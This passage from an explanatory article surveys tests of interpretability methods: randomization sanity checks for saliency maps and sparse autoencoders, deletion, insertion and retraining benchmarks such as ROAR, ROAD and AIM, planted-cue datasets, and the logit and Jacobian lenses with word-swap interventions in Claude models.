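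Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave substantially different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Grad-CAM's maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but still had positive values over most of the digit. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, values changed sign but the digit's shape remained, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a network that can recognize digits.

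This test addresses a more practical worry than the random-weights test does, since few people would use an untrained network by accident but many train on faulty labels. The team gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the test images. A digit image contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can match even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

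They therefore designed three tasks in which the two maps should differ. In the first, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each digit image could also contain a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the third, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

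The comparisons are by eye, but they show that guided maps can depend on what a network has learned. This fits the view of Zheng and colleagues that such maps show which parts of the input a network uses. It is less reassuring for ordinary photographs of one object in the middle, where the original result still holds. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all, since both methods they tried pass it once the task is suitable.

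Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when one scrambles the weights, yet on 1,000 photographs they did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that lowered the network's confidence when blurred. Part of the explanation is that the scrambling test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

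(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a small constant. Two maps of random static have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 1 and a C of 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result because the map has changed completely. Gradient maps of deep networks look rather like static, so they may score well partly for that reason.

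Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose the activations in one region are ten times as strong as those in another region of equal size. If the randomly weighted sum of the strong activations is positive, the sum of the weak ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, are even harder to disrupt. When the team scrambled one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

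These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. But their point about intact layers doesn't apply to guided backpropagation's failure at the final step, when no trained layer is left.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise in the map. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise seems to explain little of the gap.

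Their "efficient" version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures the rise in the map's entropy H, which is higher when the pixel values are spread more evenly over their range:

score = (H after − H before) / H before

An increase in entropy from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. A higher score is considered better because a map of a meaningless network should be more disorderly. Guided backpropagation scores higher than plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original verdict, but its score may be misleading. Guided maps of a trained network leave out part of the photograph, while maps of a random network include more of it. This could raise the entropy even though the method is only redrawing its input.

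Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves from 0 to 1, according to whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, at least one repaired version scored higher than the original, though often only slightly, and the highest score was 0.74. In some settings, the efficient version ranked random maps above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one form of LRP.

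All ten methods tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent when the network did, so they all pass if the test is scored pass or fail. A pass is weak evidence for a method, because a program that drew new random static for every network would also pass, as would a gradient map with its signs reversed. The overlay of the horse detector in the first section's toy network would pass too, because scrambling the weights would destroy the detector, even though the detector has no effect on the score. A near-failure is more informative, because it means that on pictures like those in the test, viewers can't tell from the overlay whether the network has learned anything.

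### Concepts from random networks

Concept displays need the same kind of test, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will return a list of concepts for any network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the models' trained weights, their weights before training, and random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that "cat" became a different list of numbers every time it occurred.

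They then took 100 concepts from each SAE. A larger language model read passages in which a concept was active and wrote a description of it. Using only that description, it then judged whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the concept. For the largest Pythia model, the scores on this task overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier study in which such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

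A random network still gives each word its own consistent list of numbers, so an SAE can easily find a concept that is active only on the word "the", and such a concept is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each concept's activations were spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The SAEs had found something different in the trained models, but the description scores did not reflect the difference.

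The team therefore doesn't claim that SAEs fail on trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised model and develop measures of how abstract a concept is. SAE researchers seem to accept the result with a qualification. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, relays replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others that the findings are valid but depend partly on the particular system that wrote and scored the descriptions. That is a fair defence of SAEs, but not of the many studies that rely on such systems.

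### Random parts in the SAE

Heap and colleagues scrambled the network that the SAE was supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scrambled parts of the SAE rather than the network.

They began with artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They created 3,200 concepts as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them into each example. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of concepts and the right number active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reproduce most of the variation while missing most of the true concepts.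 When all concepts were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200.

With real language models there is no list of true concepts, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In one, the dictionary consisted of random directions that never changed. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder, which computes how strongly each concept is active, kept random weights, and training could adjust only its thresholds and the dictionary. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 concepts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

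| SAE | Variation reproduced | Accuracy using one concept | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column shows how well the single most useful concept predicts a property of a text, such as its language or topic. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping concept strengths can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Descriptions written by a language model were about as accurate for the SAE whose dictionary stayed close to its starting values (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

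Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which is too strong a claim. For their headline figures, they use the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline does well on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of how much variation they reproduced, in 21 of 30 for single-concept accuracy and in 20 of 30 for editing.

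The near-random dictionary also has more freedom than it seems. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept:

new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × concept

This works whenever the start and the concept are at right angles, and nearly all pairs of random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions almost are. Their typical similarity is about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. The completely random dictionary is the cleaner comparison. It did much worse at reproducing the states and at editing, but its accuracy with one concept was still strikingly high, at 0.692. The team attributes this to chance, because some of the tens of thousands of random directions will correlate with almost any property. A viewer who searches a large dictionary for a concept that lights up on wheels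 may also find one that matches only by chance.

In an earlier abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but the later version concludes only that current measures can't certify that they do. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE train all three handicapped versions on the same data, apply the same measures to them, repeat the training with several random starts where possible, and report the gap for each measure instead of a single verdict.

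A small gap between a trained SAE and a random one could mean that the trained SAE learned little or that the test is poor at telling SAEs apart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, from which Korznikov and colleagues took several of their measures. He found that two of SAEBench's measures shouldn't be used at all and that the others are noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed.

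Defenders of SAEs have responded more on steering a model's behaviour than on the random baselines. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes on a song about the dispute, Chris Potts mentions a paper arguing that SAEs can outperform simple methods at steering. Success at steering would be good evidence that some concepts are real, but it doesn't address the random-baseline results. Potts also points out that even an SAE with no reconstruction error wouldn't have a unique set of concepts. The research group EleutherAI found that two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights, shared about 53% of their concepts. Many of the unshared concepts were also interpretable. Two people who each trained an SAE on the same network could therefore label the same input with different, equally sensible concepts.

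There is less evidence on images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with completely untrained ones by looking at photographs that activated each concept to different degrees. Some of the trained concepts were clearly more coherent in two of the four layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two. The study of CFM described earlier used random images and regions as controls, which are easier to beat than the concepts of an SAE trained on a scrambled CLIP.

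## Tests that delete image regions or plant a known answer

Scrambling a network's weights shows whether a map depends on the network at all, but not whether the highlighted regions matter to the answer. Deleting those regions and seeing how the answer changes is a more direct test.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores that researchers still use. To compute the deletion score, a program blanks out regions of the image in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. To compute the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores regions in the same order, and a large area under the curve is good.

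Suppose a photograph has four equal regions that show a dog's head, its body, a ball and some grass. Map A ranks them in that order and map B ranks them in reverse. The probability of "dog" might fall like this:

| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives map A an area of (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) / 4 = 0.225. Map B gets 0.675, so map A is better.

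This test doesn't require anyone to mark where the dog is, and a map can get credit for highlighting the background, such as the road beneath a car, if the classifier relies on it. The test would also show that a map highlighting the horse is misleading for the toy network from the first section, because deleting the horse wouldn't change the network's score.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, because a spread-out map restores more of the useful surroundings early. The insertion effect may have helped Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, which hides random parts of a coarse grid thousands of times and averages the results. On ResNet-50, it beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.727 to 0.677) and deletion (0.108 to 0.123, where lower is better).

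### Damage from the filling

As with occlusion maps, the network may react to the filling itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region is restored on a plain background, a classifier may take it for a balloon. To reduce this, they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they fill regions with a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often guess what was in a small blurred patch.

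Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that a map is accurate unless deleting random regions gives a much flatter curve.

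### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the modified images. They repeated this for 18 attribution methods, three datasets and several amounts of deletion. If a map ranks the informative pixels highest, the retrained networks should do badly.

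These results are for Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, with the highest-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Networks trained on the undamaged photographs reached 84.5% accuracy.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (how much the gradients vary under noise) | 15.7% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% |
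| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% |

Four well-known methods did worse than chance, and squaring the gradients before averaging them moved SmoothGrad from worst to best. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative gradients to the top of the ranking, but squaring a single map without averaging helped only a little. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, though they noticed that the two successful methods deleted whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels.

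ROAR measures how much information is left in the data after deletion, and a retrained network may use that information differently from the original. A worse-than-chance score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a map is wrong about the original model. Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry the answer. When the other 12 are deleted first, accuracy quickly collapses without retraining, but with retraining it holds until the informative four start to go. They take this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also contain the same random noise, and the original model can use the other 12 to subtract it from the informative four. That model therefore does depend on the 12, as the test without retraining correctly showed. Similarly, if the toy network's watermark were deleted, a retrained network could learn to recognise horses,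 and a map that had correctly highlighted the watermark would score badly on ROAR.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one being explained, but argue that a large drop in accuracy is still good evidence for a map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the drop may only reflect the map's shape. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% with scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels can make up for a single missing pixel but not for a missing block.

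They then blurred real attribution maps, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps already accounted statistically for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results. The ranking in the table is therefore poor evidence about which methods are faithful.

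### Filling that is harder to detect

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map always covers the object, a retrained network can recognise the outline of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the outlines of deleted areas in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. ROAR could therefore penalise a map for tracing the object well.

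Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise:

new value = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. The holes become much harder to detect.

Rong and colleagues checked for consistency by ranking eight methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. In the second case, accuracy should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 when they filled the holes with one colour and retrained, and 0.61 with the new filling. Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, which ROAR had placed below chance, was the worst of four variants in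 one order and the best in the other with the single colour, but the best in both with the new filling. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out and needs less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

Consistency doesn't make the rankings right, though. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Adversarial information masking

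Filling a deleted region with the average of its neighbours can leave some of the deleted information in the picture. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) instead makes a second, adversarial version of the image, with many small changes chosen to increase the network's error. The changes are just strong enough that replacing the whole image with this version reduces accuracy to about chance. *AIM* then copies pixels from the adversarial version into the regions that the map ranks highest, so it needs neither a black patch nor a rule for guessing what was there.

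The table shows how far accuracy fell as more of the top regions were replaced, averaged over three image datasets and three networks. A value of 1 is the fall when everything is replaced.

| Map | Black filling | Neighbour average | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Plain gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Random order | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

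When deleted regions were filled with black, a random order did as well as Grad-CAM, and Integrated Gradients did best. With the other two fillings, every map beat the random order and Grad-CAM did best. A second run that deletes the least important regions first can partly correct for the damage done by black patches, if the score is the area between the two curves. On that score, a random order gets about zero and Grad-CAM clearly beats plain gradients with all three fillings. AIM's official winner on images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM, beat Grad-CAM by only 0.538 to 0.533.

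How the deleted regions were filled mattered far more on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Plain gradients had the largest area between the curves of any method, 0.657, when the filling was neighbour averages, but only 0.003 when it was AIM, no better than a random order.

Hsieh and colleagues report that AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, but on ImageNet, neighbour averages were more consistent for all three networks. AIM also makes limited changes to the image instead of removing parts of it, so the dog's head stays in the picture. The test shows where adversarial changes can most easily make the network's output wrong, and those regions may not be the ones the network used to produce its original output.

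### Seven methods on breast scans

In September 2026 Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much such choices matter in a medical setting. They tested seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies three-dimensional breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right for 57% of the 116 test scans. They deleted patches in four ways: with a value darker than anything in the scans, with a brighter one, with the darkest value in the scan itself, and by attention masking, which makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations. These are some of the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

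| Map | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout adds gradients for a chosen class to the attention rollout described earlier, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. All of these maps are clearly better than chance with attention masking, but someone using black filling could conclude that none of them is. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored best with every filling, but their order varied, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error.

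Grad-CAM also had an advantage because its maps were computed for one class, while ordinary attention maps don't depend on the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.413 for ordinary attention rollout. Some of Grad-CAM's lead evidently came from information about the class, but the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so the loss of sign may explain part of the change.

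They say the size of the deleted pieces can also affect the results, but they didn't vary it. The experiment with rectangles and scattered pixels suggests that the effect could be large.

### "Why dog?" and "why dog rather than cat?"

Even with a perfect way of removing regions, a test has to match the question that the map is meant to answer. Suppose a network computes these scores:

dog = 2 × fur + snout

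cat = 2 × fur + whiskers

Suppose a photograph shows an animal with fur and a snout, and the network gives it a dog score of 3 and a cat score of 2. Deleting the fur lowers the dog score to 1 and the cat score to 0. Deleting the snout lowers the dog score to 2 and leaves the cat score unchanged. Fur is the better answer to "why dog?" because deleting it lowers the dog score more. But the snout is the answer to "why dog rather than cat?" because "dog" still leads "cat" by 1 without the fur, while the two are tied without the snout.

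Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, argue that these questions need different maps and different measures. They also distinguish questions about one class, such as "why husky?", from questions about a group, such as "why dog?". To test a map of what favours "cat" over "dog", they delete the highlighted regions step by step and compute

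area under the curve of [P(dog) − P(cat)]

If the map is right, the dog class's lead should grow. Three other measures cover a class compared with the rest of its group, a whole group, and one group compared with another.

The distinction is sound, but ordinary deletion tests capture it better than the paper suggests. They usually measure probabilities, which depend on the scores of all classes. If dog and cat were the only classes in the example, deleting the fur would leave the probability of "dog" at 73%.

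The new measures also changed the ranking of methods very little. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four ranked five methods in the same order, from best to worst: Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Three of the paper's four authors helped to develop IIA. When an older measure of contrast ranked IIA third, Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that the measure was flawed, which is hard to accept without independent evidence that IIA's maps are better. They also report that blur, noise and other fillings gave the same trends as black, but the results for breast scans and spectrograms show that this can't be assumed elsewhere.

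### Planting the answer

Deletion tests have no known correct answer to check an overlay against. Researchers can create one by designing the images or labels so that they know in advance what matters.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. To answer a question like "what colour is the small cube?", a network has to find the cube, and the program that drew the scene records exactly which pixels belong to it. Those pixels serve as the answer key. The paper's comparison of ten methods contradicted some conclusions of earlier studies. But the key marks the objects the question depends on, and a network might also use others, for example to work out which cube is small.

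*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Software can draw the same bird without its beak, so researchers can measure how much the beak mattered without putting a black patch on the picture. Removing a part never produces a different valid species, because every species has all five. The test compares whole parts, which are closer than single pixels to what people want to know about.

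Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify existing datasets so that the correct attribution is known. As an extreme example, suppose someone shuffles all the labels and then adds a watermark to every picture now labelled "horse". A network that picks out the "horses" among new pictures must be using the watermark, because nothing else predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in saliency maps, in attention, and in models that select a few words as the reason for their answer. They recommend testing new methods this way before relying on them.

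A less demanding test only compares two networks. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects into scenes and trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter more to the first network, so its maps should give the object more weight. The networks did differ in this way. Without the objects, the object classifier was right only 9.7% of the time, about chance for ten classes.

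Researchers can also use answer keys to check the deletion tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight methods on an artificial task with a designed key. Integrated Gradients came first on both insertion and deletion but seventh against the key. IBA, which uses noise to block information inside the network, came second against the key but seventh on insertion and eighth on deletion. The paper reports correlations with the key of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, but the correlations calculated from its printed rankings are about −0.36 and −0.19. Either way, insertion was no guide to the correct ranking in this task.

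A planted cue is usually a single, compact feature that predicts the label almost perfectly, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs may combine hundreds of weak, overlapping cues, such as fur, posture and background. A method that finds a watermark could still fail to separate those cues. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, since a method that misses the only useful cue in an image is unlikely to do better when there are many. Even then, the region marked as the correct answer can be larger than the part the network uses, for example if it recognises a watermark by one corner.

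Planted cues most closely resemble shortcuts such as hospital tags and photographers' watermarks, which are also compact and highly predictive. But researchers who plant a cue know where to look for it, an advantage they wouldn't have with an unknown shortcut.

### When the measures disagree

These tests often give conflicting results. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Tomsett and colleagues that found "an alarmingly low agreement" between measures that don't retrain the network. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of maps. Researchers still use the scores because they have nothing better. For instance, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores for their brain scans but call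 both measures imperfect, because both test the network on kinds of input that were not in its training data.

Some disagreement between tests is harmless. Rong and colleagues doubt that measures should agree perfectly, because one method may be good at finding the most important regions and another at finding the irrelevant ones. Tests that fill the deleted regions differently also measure slightly different things, so it is a mistake to treat any one result as a general grade for the method.

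A claim that one method is the most faithful should therefore hold for several fillings and both orders of deletion, and the method should beat random regions of the same size and shape, since scattered random pixels are too easy to beat. The lead of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout on the breast scans meets the first of these conditions, so it is more credible than the order of the two. For a single overlay, it is often simpler to test the claim drawn from it than to rank methods. If a map suggests that a classifier relied on a hospital tag, one can replace the tag with the surrounding background, with blur and with a tag from another hospital, and do the same to an equally large area elsewhere. If only the changes to the tag alter the classifier's answer, the claim is well supported for that image, whichever formula produced the map.

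## Word readouts of internal states and what happens when they are altered

Deletion tests alter the image, so the network runs on an unusual picture. Researchers with access to a network's internal states can instead change one partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue from there. Language models are convenient for this because software can translate their internal states into words. Researchers can use the same calculation to alter a state so that it stands for a different word.

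### The logit lens

After the last layer, a language model rescales a token's residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds, and multiplies it by a table, W_U, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the scores for the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the state h from an earlier layer:

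logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual display is a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell contains the top-scoring word, which the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, shows an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small language model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top words are fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

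The logit lens may show "spider" only near the end even if the model identifies the spider earlier, because the lens reads early layers as if they encoded words in the same way as the last one. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the final step uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". If the later layers swap the two numbers, an early state of (0.2, 1) becomes (1, 0.2) and leads to "spider". The logit lens leaves out the swap and shows "eight".

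### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a correction for this problem, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking what happens if the state at layer ℓ and position t changes by a tiny amount Δ. The final states at that position and at every later position t′ change too:

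change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × Δ

The table of derivatives in brackets is a Jacobian, like the one in *Jacobian Scopes*, except that it starts from a middle layer instead of the input. For a single text, it mixes the state's general tendency to make the model say a certain word with the role the state happens to play in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average the table over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training data, over all starting positions, and over all positions from there on:

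J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

The readout then translates the state with this average table before applying the usual final step:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the two-number example, J is the table that swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly shows "spider". If J leaves every state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Computing J takes many backward passes, but afterwards each readout needs only one extra multiplication per layer.

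On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. "Legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. Including later positions in the average helps with words like these, which are useful to the model but aren't the next word. After "Michael Jordan", for instance, "basketball" is rarely the next word but may well come up later.

An older method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation table for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps. A state that contains "spider" is a good predictor of "eight", so a table trained on predictions can show "eight" before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this because it measures effects instead of correlations, but it averages those effects across contexts, so they can cancel out. If a direction raises a word's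 score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the word never appears, just as a channel can vanish from a Grad-CAM map.

### Pinned words

The Anthropic team's display shows a grid of the top words at each position and layer, as with the logit lens. Clicking on a cell brings up longer lists. The user can also pin a word to see a heat map of its rank in every cell.

In one of the team's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, responds to the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply" by simply counting to five. The pinned words include "counting", "halfway" and "done", which track its progress. "Halfway" and "done" are in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the lens is not just repeating the text. "Thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" are also near the top of the lists. In the last few layers, the lists switch to the next word of the output.

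The words about introspection are harder to interpret. In a related test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" was the top word in several layers. But the team also found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. "Consciousness" may therefore appear because the prompt contains "introspect". Its appearance isn't evidence that the model has experiences, and the paper takes no position on whether it does. Pinning also makes selective reading easy, because a user can choose the most striking words from a vocabulary of many thousands.

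### Swapping one word for another

To find out whether the model uses a word in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Each word has a direction in the residual stream, given by its row in the table W_U J_ℓ. Suppose a state contains an amount a of "spider" and an amount b of "ant". The new state is

h_new = h + (b − a) × v_spider + (a − b) × v_ant

where the v's are the two directions. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the new state contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything unrelated to the two directions stays the same.

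With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

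The team then measured how often such swaps put the predicted answer in first place:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Unspoken step in 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| One word used in several kinds of question, 192 trials | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 53% |

The last two rows test whether different parts of the model use the same direction. If they do, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers to questions about its capital, language and continent, and in this example it did. Over all 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, most swaps at normal strength failed. The failures occurred mainly where the original word had been weak in the readout. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers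 in some other way, or may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's number words.

The lens did show larger numbers during a calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answered 49. The lens showed 21 first, about 71% of the way through the network, then 42, and finally 49. When the team altered the states at different depths, each intermediate result mattered at the depth where the lens had shown it. This is better evidence than the order of the words alone, because any reader would expect that order.

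### What a changed answer proves

A successful swap proves that the altered state can affect the answer in the predicted way. It doesn't prove that the model normally gets its answer like this. Suppose the toy network from the first section computes

score for "horse" = 2 × watermark + ReLU(horse − 5)

and that the horse detector's activation never exceeds 1 in real photographs. The detector then never affects an answer. But if someone sets its activation to 8, the score rises by 3, and the detector appears to matter. Exchanging two amounts that are already in the state makes this mistake less likely. Doubling the strength of a swap makes it more likely, so the 53% in the table is weaker evidence than the 40%.

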